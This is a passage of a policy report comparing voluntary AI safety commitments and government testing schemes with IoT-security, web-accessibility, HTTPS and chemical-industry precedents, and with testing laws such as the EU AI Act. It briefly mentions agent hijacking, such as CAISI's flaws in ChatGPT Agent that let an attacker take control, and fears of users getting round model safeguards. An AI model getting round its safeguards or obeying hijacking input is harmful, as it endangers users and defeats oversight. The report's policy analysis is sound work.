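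Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave it a point for every indicator it had demonstrably met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. Many of the disagreements arose because the promises were vague, such as one simply to protect children.

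OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The average was 53%. The scores on testing were less impressive than OpenAI's total suggests:

- All 16 companies reported what their models could do.
- Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk named in the commitments.
- Only the same two showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a US institute test their models directly.

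Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that doesn't fit the individual scores.) The second-lowest average, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

Some of the totals overstate what the companies did. Four of the 30 indicators concern labelling AI-generated sound and images, and companies that made neither could get all four points without doing anything. That adds 13 percentage points to a company's score, as much as Apple's entire score.

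In other ways the study may be too harsh. The White House did not set up a system to monitor the promises, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company with an excellent programme for catching spies among its staff would get no credit if it kept the programme secret. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report about six months after making such promises, so that outsiders can tell whether a company has failed to act or has just not disclosed what it did.

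It's also unclear how much the promises changed companies' behavior. The first seven signatories scored 69% on average, and the eight that joined two months later scored 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the best results came from companies that would have tested anyway.

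The evidence behind these scores is two years old, and some companies have since done more. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with the US government in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google and Microsoft would therefore probably now earn the point for sharing information with the government. But Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro seems inconsistent with its promise to publish safety evaluations.

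### What companies promise in their own policies

Since 2023, some developers have also published frontier safety policies, which describe how they will test their most capable models for severe risks and respond to the results. Under a typical policy, the company names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, and tests its models for signs of it. If a model comes close to having that ability, the company adds safeguards against misuse and theft. If those safeguards aren't good enough, it holds back the release or stops developing the model.

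Sixteen companies promised to publish such a policy at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They include smaller developers such as South Korea's Naver and Magic, which makes coding models. METR compared what the policies contain:

| Promise | Policies with it, of 12 | Policies without it |
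|---|---|---|
| Set out when or how often to test | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Try to draw out the model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Hold back a release if safeguards are inadequate | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Halt development if safeguards are inadequate | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Have someone oversee whether the company follows the policy | 12 | None |

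Seven companies make all of the first three promises: Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other five could follow their policies fully and still test too rarely or too weakly, or release a model after a bad result.

The table doesn't show how firm each promise is. METR counts xAI among the companies with conditions for holding back a release, but xAI's policy describes procedures that the company "may utilize". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found no procedure at xAI that connected dangerous test results to release decisions.

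The policies also cover different hazards. Meta's covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Google DeepMind's adds harmful manipulation, misalignment and the automation of AI research. Cohere's concentrates on more immediate problems, such as malware and illegal discrimination. If Meta and Cohere each tested for everything in their policies, their tests would overlap only on cybersecurity.

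A California law now requires large developers to follow the policies they publish, so these promises are no longer entirely voluntary. But each company still writes its own policy and can revise it.

### Weaker promises to stop

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which METR used in its comparison, included conditions for halting both release and development. Anthropic has since adopted version 3.0. The Future of Life Institute criticises the company for retreating from its commitment to pause and wants it to reverse the change.

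According to the institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach the limits the companies set. Its reviewers said these changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Some of the companies justify the change by citing competition, and make a pause depend on what their rivals do. The usual argument is that a careful company that stops alone gives the lead to a less careful one. If a rival is three months behind and will release an equally dangerous model anyway, a pause by the leader delays the danger by three months at most. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed having the option to slow down or pause, and the head of Google DeepMind has expressed support for a pause. But all of these proposals require companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop together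 on terms that each can verify.

This is a serious argument against pausing alone, but it makes a company's response to a bad test result depend on what its competitors do, which the test doesn't measure. If every company waits for the others, none may pause, even when the result means they all should. A law covering every developer in a country would deal with the problem among those developers, but not with competition from abroad.

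The companies that weakened these pledges still run tests. The institute had seven outside experts grade nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. For risk assessment, which includes testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. The other four, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, failed. The institute praised OpenAI's wide range of tests and its work with outside testers, but told it to assess the risks of using a model widely within the company before that use begins rather than afterwards.

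These grades are partly a matter of opinion, because the reviewers chose how much weight to give each piece of evidence. A company's grade also depends on whether it answered the institute's own survey. The changes to the pause pledges are better evidence than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new policies.

A company can also keep a promise to test and still test badly. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a New York Times report based on internal OpenAI emails. The report alleges that executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks, and that the company ignored staff warnings about cybersecurity. Hugging Face was hacked months later, and OpenAI now faces a class-action lawsuit over the hack.

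### The US government's voluntary tests

In 2026 the US government asked developers for early access to their models so that officials could test them, a more demanding request than asking developers to promise to test their own models. The government's main testing centre, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department and works through voluntary agreements with developers. Three companies signed agreements in May, and OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute.

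The government also acted without such an agreement. KQ2, a local news station, reported that the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and its public version, Fable, because it feared users could get around their safeguards. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its strongest model to government-approved partners. Anthropic said the government was overreacting and had not based its decision on technical facts. OpenAI called the approach unsustainable. The government and the companies eventually resolved both disputes, and the models went on general release.

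A voluntary programme followed, through an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. (Accounts differ on whether Anthropic withdrew Fable before or after that date.) The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. It works like this:

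1. A developer may ask the government whether a model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, according to another law firm, Pillsbury.
2. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose which trusted partners get the model early.

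A developer can decline at any stage, and the order sets no penalty for declining. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory system of licences or permits.

Officials finished the White House's framework for voluntary AI testing by its August deadline. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the tests measure how well a model could carry out cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

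The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. But around the start of November, the administration declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a separate agreement with President Trump. Microsoft and Amazon, which both have frontier safety policies, did not sign.

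*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, during training and use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

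The agreement created no new legal duties, and the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) also welcomed the agreement as a step towards self-regulation, but noted that it left open other questions about governing frontier AI.

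At first the promises had no dates. In December, the companies accepted some, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly when it will introduce technical safety controls |
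| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is keeping its promises |

These promises are much easier to check than those of 2023, because each company either will or won't have hired an auditor by New Year's Day. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire one on 31 December, give it little access and still keep every promise in the table.

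Companies have continued to sign new pledges. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral joined the Paris Call for AI Safety, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). In December, several leading developers accepted ten principles for responsible AI drawn up after a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

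### How voluntary testing compares with a legal duty

A testing law is meant to ensure that somebody tests every covered model. The voluntary system reaches at least five of the largest American developers, but outsiders can't tell what share of powerful models it covers. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to all models but didn't say which companies were taking part. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the government had largely left open-source developers out when it previewed the framework. This gap is troubling because developers can't recall open weights.

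These efforts cover a narrow but sensible range of hazards. The August framework focuses on hacking, and CAISI also tests for biological and other threats to national security. Neither would fill the gaps in model cards on subjects such as social bias. The September accord also covers alignment, but each company designs its own controls.

The voluntary system does best at giving testers access to models. NIST (2026), which houses CAISI, says developers often give the centre versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. It says the agreements also lead to voluntary improvements in products.

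Voluntary testing can make AI products safer. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could take control about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, and the threat of a fine would probably not have made the repair faster. CAISI had received early access to the product, though it did this testing after release. The UK institute also examined OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including unreleased prototypes, and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to fixes. These cases don't show how often a company acts on such reports, because it is more likely to publicise a problem it fixed than one it left alone.

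Effort is a weaker point. CAISI had less than $15 million in annual funding and about 30 staff, a third as many as its British counterpart, according to an August CNN report carried by KEYT. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reported in June that CISA, one of the agencies designing the new cyber tests, had lost a third of its staff. A 30-day window may be enough for automated hacking tests, but it's too short for an eight-week laboratory study like Active Site's. Testing required by law would face the same shortages.

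Public disclosure of test results has moved backwards. *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reports that in June the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. Testing continues, but the results stay inside the government. There is a reasonable case for keeping some of them secret, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. But a blanket rule also hides harmless and useful findings, such as CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models, which a June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) praised.

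Secrecy also makes it harder to judge whether the testers are independent. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* had pointed out in July that no law set out the centre's responsibilities. An administration can therefore change what the centre tests, or whom it answers to, without asking Congress.

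Finally, a bad result has no fixed consequence. Under the June order, a developer can read the government's findings and release the model anyway. The government could still respond with export controls, as it did with Anthropic, but no published rule specifies which test results would lead to them. Developers therefore can't plan for these controls, and the public can't tell when officials should have imposed them.

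That power also makes companies' cooperation since the summer harder to interpret. A company that saw the government force a competitor to withdraw its best model may hand over its own for testing because it fears the same treatment. Its participation would then be poor evidence that developers submit to testing when nobody can make them.

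## What happened when security and accessibility standards were voluntary?

Voluntary standards have mostly spread slowly, even when they cost little to follow. Years after the standards were published, most makers of smart devices and nearly all leading websites still didn't meet them. American chemical companies that joined their industry's environmental program cut pollution no faster than those that stayed out. Web encryption spread much faster, growing from under 40% of page loads to about 80% in just over four years, after the certificates it needs became free and browsers began to warn people about sites without one.

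These cases have run for longer than AI companies' pledges to test their models, and outsiders have been able to measure the results.

### Smart devices in the UK

In October 2016, attackers used a program called Mirai to take over poorly secured devices, such as internet-connected cameras, and flood other computers with traffic. The UK government began reviewing such devices that December. In October 2018 it published the final version of a Code of Practice for consumer "Internet of Things" (IoT) devices, everyday objects that connect to the internet. The code's 13 guidelines were voluntary. Manufacturers also got a free document showing how the guidelines matched other countries' standards.

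The three most important guidelines were modest: manufacturers should not give every device the same password, should tell people where to report security flaws, and should say how long the device will get security updates.

The government consulted on a law only seven months after introducing the code. DCMS's *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things* (2020) explains why. More than 90% of 331 manufacturers supplying the UK lacked an adequate system for handling reports of flaws. Buyers weren't putting much pressure on them either. Among consumers who didn't rank security in their top four considerations, 72% said they assumed it was already built in.

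The 90% figure dates from 2018, before the code had much chance to work. Later statements are better evidence of the code's effect. In 2020, the UK government said many organisations had adopted the guidelines, but that change "has not been swift enough". In 2021, the government complained in its *Government response to the call for views* that some manufacturers still used universal default passwords.

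The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act and its regulations made versions of the three guidelines compulsory from 29 April 2024. A company that breaks the rules can face a penalty of up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, plus up to £20,000 a day if the breach continues, according to *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a report for the UK's technology department (DSIT).

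### Did the law speed things up?

The IoT Security Foundation publishes a yearly count of how many manufacturers worldwide give security researchers a way to report flaws. The figures below come from *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026).

| Year | Manufacturers with a way to report flaws | What the UK government did |
|---|---|---|
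| 2018 | 9.7% | Published the voluntary code |
| 2019 | 13.3% | Consulted on a law |
| 2020 | 18.9% | Said it would legislate |
| 2021 | 21.6% | Introduced the bill |
| 2022 | 27.1% | Brought the Act into force, without detailed rules |
| 2023 | 24.0% | Made the detailed rules |
| 2024 | 35.6% | Began applying the rules in April |
| 2025 | 40.5% | Continued applying them |

The share of manufacturers with a way to report flaws seems to have jumped when the law took effect, much of it because the sample had changed. In 2023 the researchers expanded the sample from 332 manufacturers to 446. The number with a way to report flaws rose from 90 to 107, but the share fell because a smaller proportion of the added companies had one. The share grew by an average of 4.4 percentage points a year between 2018 and 2022, and by 4.5 points a year between 2022 and 2025.

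Manufacturers new to the sample also lower the average. Only 16 of the 68 added in 2025 (24%) had a way to report flaws, compared with 43% of the other 423.

It's also hard to say how much of the earlier growth was voluntary. Manufacturers had known since January 2020 that a law was coming, and some probably prepared for it. The EU also adopted its Cyber Resilience Act in October 2024, with most duties applying from late 2027, and Australia made rules much like the UK's that apply to devices manufactured from March 2026.

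The evidence for the law is stronger under a stricter test. UK rules also require a manufacturer to say when it will respond to a report. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Neve and Rogers, 2024) reports that the share of manufacturers meeting both requirements rose from 9.4% to 21.2% in the year the law took effect. It reached 27.7% in 2025. The other 72.3% aren't necessarily all breaking UK law, because the sample is global and some may not sell in the UK.

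The best evidence comes from a yearly comparison of large retailers in three places, in which researchers check which manufacturers of the popular devices sold there provide a way to report flaws.

| Retailers in | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 56% | 73% | 86% |
| EU | 57% | 61% | 77% |
| US | 38% | 45% | 78% |

The UK and EU figures started at the same level. In the year when only the UK's law took effect, the UK figure rose by 17 points, the EU's by 5 and the US's by 7. That's roughly what we would expect if the law worked, although each figure up to 2024 is based on only 41 to 75 manufacturers.

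The following year the US gained 32 points without a comparable law. Some of this could be a side effect of the British rules, since a company that writes a policy for British customers can use it everywhere. The researchers also changed their method. In 2025 they checked at most 15 popular manufacturers per shop, whereas a year earlier they had checked 29 at Walmart. This may have raised the US figure, because the best-known brands are probably the most likely to have a policy.

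Retailers under the same law also differ widely. In 2025, all the manufacturers checked at Currys, John Lewis and Argos gave people a way to report security flaws, compared with 60% of those checked at Amazon UK. The law makes sellers responsible as well as manufacturers, and a chain that picks its own stock can drop a supplier more easily than a marketplace can check thousands of them.

### A policy isn't security

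Panesar and colleagues sensibly treat a missing policy for reporting flaws as a warning sign, but having a policy is much weaker evidence that a product is secure. The exercise company Peloton and the barbecue maker Weber both passed the stricter test in 2025. Yet according to data from the platform that handles their reports, Peloton met the platform's recommended response times only 11% of the time, and Weber 33%. Qardio, which made heart monitors, also passed, even though it had stopped shipping products in late 2024 and researchers had found several flaws in its apps and its blood pressure monitor.

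Some manufacturers seem to have done the minimum. Many of the new policies were in the legal section of a website or so well hidden that the researchers could find them only with a search engine.

Asking companies what they do is even less reliable. Just before the law took effect, 19 of the 33 manufacturers in the DSIT survey (58%) said they published a contact point for all their products. The researchers looked for public evidence of this from a separate set of 70 companies and found it for 24 (34%). Survey teams had approached 394 manufacturers, and some declined because they feared the consequences of admitting they didn't comply. Those that answered generally found the requirements easy to implement, so technical difficulty can't explain why so few had met them in the five and a half years since the final code.

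Enforcement has been gentle so far. In the year to March 2026, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) completed over 100 product assessments and checked more than 200 reporting policies, according to its *Delivery Report 2025/26*. OPSS mainly advised companies, helped them correct problems and gathered evidence for later enforcement. It lists the formal actions it has published since October 2025 under construction products and product safety, with no separate heading for device security.

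Devices sold to businesses are the best evidence that a law may be unnecessary. Of the 48 manufacturers of business devices that Panesar and colleagues track, 44 (92%) had a reporting policy, although the UK law covers only consumer products. Professional buyers may ask more questions than consumers do. But a reporting policy was again a poor indicator of security. The UK government's *Call for views on enterprise connected device security* (2025) describes tests in which a security firm found serious flaws in several commonly used business devices. The government had published voluntary security principles for these devices, but techUK's *Government call for views on cyber security of enterprise connected devices* (2025) reports that few manufacturers used them or knew about them. In April 2026 the government said it would look at possible regulation because respondents wanted more than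 voluntary adoption.

This case is an imperfect guide to AI because a safety test, unlike publishing a contact page, can immediately produce bad results. The British rules also don't require anyone to test whether a device can withstand an attack. However, there are far fewer frontier AI developers than device manufacturers, so outsiders can watch each one more closely.

### Free checkers and inaccessible websites

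Website accessibility is a closer parallel to open evaluation tools, because both the standard and the software that checks sites against it are free. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines explain how to build a site that people with disabilities can use. For example, each image should have a written description that a screen reader can speak to a blind visitor.

WebAIM, an accessibility organisation at Utah State University, runs its checker, WAVE, on the home pages of a million leading websites every year. In 2019, 97.8% of them had detectable failures. *This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026) reports that the share fell slowly to 94.8% in 2025, then rose to 95.9% in 2026. That is an improvement of 1.9 points over seven years in which free testing tools were available.

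This measure is strict, because one line of faint text is enough to fail a page. WebAIM (2025) reports that 23.4% of pages had five errors or fewer. Pages with few errors had been getting better while those with many had been getting worse, which is what would happen if the free tools mostly helped people who already cared. The measure is also lenient in one way, since software can't detect every barrier and a page with no detected errors may still be unusable.

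The average number of errors per page fell from 56.8 in 2024 to 51 in 2025, then rose to 56.1 in 2026. Pages keep getting more complicated, which is part of the problem. The average home page had 61% more elements, such as links and images, in 2025 than six years earlier.

Most of the errors are easy to fix. Six kinds make up 96% of those detected, and they had been the same six for five years. In 2025, 79.1% of pages had text too faint to read easily and 55.5% had images without descriptions. On 15.8%, the code didn't state the page's language, which takes a few characters to add and which a screen reader needs to pronounce the words correctly. WebAIM (2026) calls it frustrating that the same problems persist when proven solutions are readily available, and argues that the effect on disabled people is easy for organisations to overlook.

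Tools meant to improve accessibility can create barriers when developers use them incorrectly. ARIA is a set of code labels that screen readers use to identify what each part of a page does. Pages that used it averaged 57 errors, compared with 27 for pages that didn't. ARIA may not have caused the extra errors, because complicated pages are more likely to use it. But 35% of the menus built with it created barriers because developers had left out parts of the code.

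### Accessibility was already a legal duty

Many of these websites were already legally required to be accessible. In the US, a law known as Section 508 requires federal agencies to make their technology accessible, and courts have often applied the Americans with Disabilities Act to private companies' websites. The UK's Equality Act 2010 also covers websites, and a 2016 EU directive covers those of public bodies. The European Accessibility Act, which extends such duties to many private businesses, took effect in June 2025 (Agiledrop, *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement*, 2026).

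The WebAIM figures are therefore evidence about free tools combined with patchy, weakly enforced laws. They are strong evidence that free tools are not enough, but they also show how little a legal duty can achieve when hardly anyone checks compliance and disabled visitors often have to sue to enforce it.

Accessibility laws seem to help where they are enforced. US government (.gov) sites averaged 19.6 errors in 2025, compared with 51 across all sites. Section 508 probably explains some of the difference, but government sites also carry few advertisements, and pages with advertisements tend to have more errors. *Resultados del estudio The WebAIM Million 2021* (2021), a Spanish-language blog post from Accesibilidad en la Web, quotes a WebAIM finding that the kinds of site facing more lawsuits and complaints were among the most improved. However, shopping sites, a frequent target of such lawsuits,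 still had the most errors of any category in 2025, averaging 71.2.

It's too early to blame the European Act for the worse result in 2026. WebAIM ran its scan about eight months after the Act took effect, and the main EU country domains it listed a year earlier accounted for only about 8% of the pages.

The comparison with AI is weakest on whether people know the standards exist. The owner of a small shop may never have heard of the accessibility guidelines and may have bought the site as a template, whereas a company that trains frontier models employs people who know which safety tests exist. Ignorance therefore explains less of the gap in AI, so publicizing the tools better would do less to close it.

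### How the web became encrypted

Encryption is the strongest case for free tools. When a site uses HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, someone on the same café wifi can't read or alter what the site and a visitor send each other. The site needs a certificate to prove it controls its address. Most owners used to pay for one and renew it by hand. In December 2015 Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service, began offering free certificates to everyone, along with software that could install and renew them automatically.

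Let's Encrypt's reports, which use data from Mozilla's Firefox browser, show how quickly encryption then spread:

| Date | Page loads using HTTPS |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | just under 40% |
| Start of 2017 | 46% |
| End of 2017 | 67% |
| End of 2018 | 77% |
| February 2020 | 81% |

No general law required this. If accessibility had improved as fast, most leading home pages would have passed WebAIM's scan years ago.

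But browser makers helped the free certificate spread by penalizing unencrypted sites. In January 2017 Google's Chrome began to mark unencrypted pages as "Not secure" if they asked for a password or card number. That October it extended the warning to any unencrypted page where a visitor typed something, and in July 2018 to all unencrypted pages. Firefox added its own warnings. Browsers also stopped letting unencrypted sites use some features, such as access to a visitor's location. Google had ranked encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results since 2014.

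The encrypted share rose by about 7 percentage points in the first year or so of free certificates, before the warnings started, and by 21 in 2017, the first year of warnings. The timing suggests that the warnings made a large difference but doesn't prove it. Google had announced its plans in September 2016, and companies that host websites needed time to build free certificates into their services. Many then switched encryption on automatically for all their customers. The US government had also ordered its agencies to encrypt their public sites by the end of 2016.

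The browsers did several things that a free tool can't do alone. They checked every site on every visit, whether or not the owner wanted it. They showed customers the result when it mattered, and the owner couldn't hide it or choose a more flattering test. Free certificates made this pressure reasonable, since the warnings would have met much more resistance if every small business had to pay a yearly fee to remove them.

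Encryption was also unusually easy to check, because a browser can tell in a fraction of a second whether a page arrived encrypted. No such check exists for whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. The browser's warning about unencrypted pages also covers only a narrow part of security, since a fraudster can avoid it by getting a free certificate for a fake bank's website.

### The chemical industry's promise

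A trade association can also put pressure on its members by embarrassing them in front of their peers. The American chemical industry tried this after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created a scheme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

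Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, with no outside review required. One code called for continuing reductions in waste, which a company could in principle satisfy by using less office paper. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

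In a study published in 2000, King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the scheme reduced pollution. They compared members with non-members across 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Their measure worked as follows:

1. They added up each facility's toxic emissions, giving more weight to more dangerous chemicals: E = Σ(w × e). Here e is the number of pounds emitted and w is 1 divided by the size of spill that triggers emergency reporting. That size is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much.
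2. For each type of chemical business in each year, they estimated what a facility with a given workforce, s, would normally emit: E* = a + b₁s + b₂s².
3. They subtracted this from the facility's actual emissions, E − E*, and put the results on a common scale. A positive result meant that the facility was dirtier than similar ones.
4. They averaged the results for each company, weighting larger facilities more, and tracked how the average changed from year to year.

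Suppose a facility emits 260 weighted units when the normal level, based on its peers' record, is 200. That puts it 60 above normal. The next year it emits 230, but the normal level has dropped to 170. The facility has cut its pollution by 30 units, but it is still 60 above normal because its peers have improved just as much.

By this measure, dirtier companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox are cautious about the second finding because members may have reported their emissions more carefully or made the easy cuts earlier. When they allowed for fixed differences between companies, membership no longer had a significant effect in either direction, though that check relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. It is safest to conclude only that they found no evidence that the scheme made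 its members improve faster.

The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but only the non-members sped up their reductions after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that the scheme may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it. If so, membership gave companies some protection, because they could point to the codes they had signed when anyone complained. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that companies are tempted to free-ride because the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so the company that did least bears only part of the harm.

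Nuclear power companies had a similar scheme that seems to have worked much better. Their association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had fewer members and a powerful government regulator behind it. It twice passed its findings about a member to that regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business article by King, adds that successful schemes tend to have a forum for negotiating new rules as circumstances change.

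The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the chemical industry's reply that it had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders verify.

Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, but it doesn't have an equally powerful regulator to back up its promises. It also lacks the kind of data that made the chemical study possible. King and Lenox could compare members of the voluntary scheme with non-members only because federal law requires large facilities in both groups to report their toxic emissions. There is no comparable public record of the tests that AI developers run, and the harm a model might do is harder to measure than emissions, which can be counted in pounds.

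### Why encryption spread and accessibility didn't

Stating a page's language is even easier than installing a free certificate, and software can check either automatically, so price doesn't explain the difference. After 2018, customers asked the owners of unencrypted online shops why their sites weren't secure, whereas the owner of an inaccessible shop usually hears nothing because a blind visitor who can't use the checkout just leaves.

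In all the more successful cases, a company that did nothing risked consequences from a browser, a retailer that could not legally sell its product, or a nuclear regulator. Progress was slow where a lagging company could expect only an offer of help from its trade association or a small chance of a lawsuit.

For AI, the businesses best placed to act like browsers are those that distribute models, such as cloud providers, app stores and Hugging Face. They could put a warning on any model without published safety tests. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon would then be judging competitors' models as well as their own, and a developer that sells from its own website could avoid the warning. Warnings also work best when they concern customers' own safety, as when they enter a card number, but most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

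A label would be most practical for something software can check without judgement. Hugging Face could, for instance, mark whether a model comes with complete logs from a named test, run on the exact version people are downloading. That would give developers a reason to run the test and publish the results, much as the browser warning gave websites a reason to get a certificate. The label wouldn't stop a developer from choosing an easy test or releasing the model after a bad result.

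## What do testing laws require, and do they lead to real testing?

The EU and China require developers to test some of their AI models, while California mainly requires developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. There is little public evidence of how much extra testing these laws have caused, because the laws are new or the test results go only to regulators. The best-studied law, New York City's rule on hiring software, led only a few employers to publish audits. Some of those audits were close to meaningless, and the city hardly checked.

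| Law | Who has to act | What they have to do about testing | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, and document both | The European Commission's AI Office |
| China's Interim Measures | Public AI services that could shape opinion or mobilise people | Complete a security assessment and register | Internet regulators |
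| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it | State government |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework | State government |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework and, from 2028, have a yearly audit | Independent auditors and state government |
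| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers that use certain hiring software | Have an outsider audit it for bias every year and publish a summary | A city department |

### The EU's duty to evaluate

*Article 55* of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Since August 2025, it has required their developers to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Developers must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. *Recital 114*, an explanatory passage in the Act, stresses testing before release. It allows internal or independent testing, so a developer's own evaluation can be enough.

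Article 55 has no list of hazards and no pass mark. The detail is in a Code of Practice from July 2025. Signing is optional, and the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show compliance in other ways. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Code asks a lot of them:

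- They must pay particular attention to four hazards, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
- Their elicitation must be at least state of the art and match what a likely attacker could do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives examples such as extra computing time, tools and fine-tuning.
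- They must have qualified independent evaluators assess the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that these evaluators should get adequate access, for example to the model's written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

The access rule would let outsiders test a closed model without its safeguards, which they normally can't do with free tools alone. But a developer can skip independent evaluators if its model is already proven comparably safe, or if the developer can't find any after reasonable efforts. Skilled evaluators are scarce, so the second exception might apply quite often.

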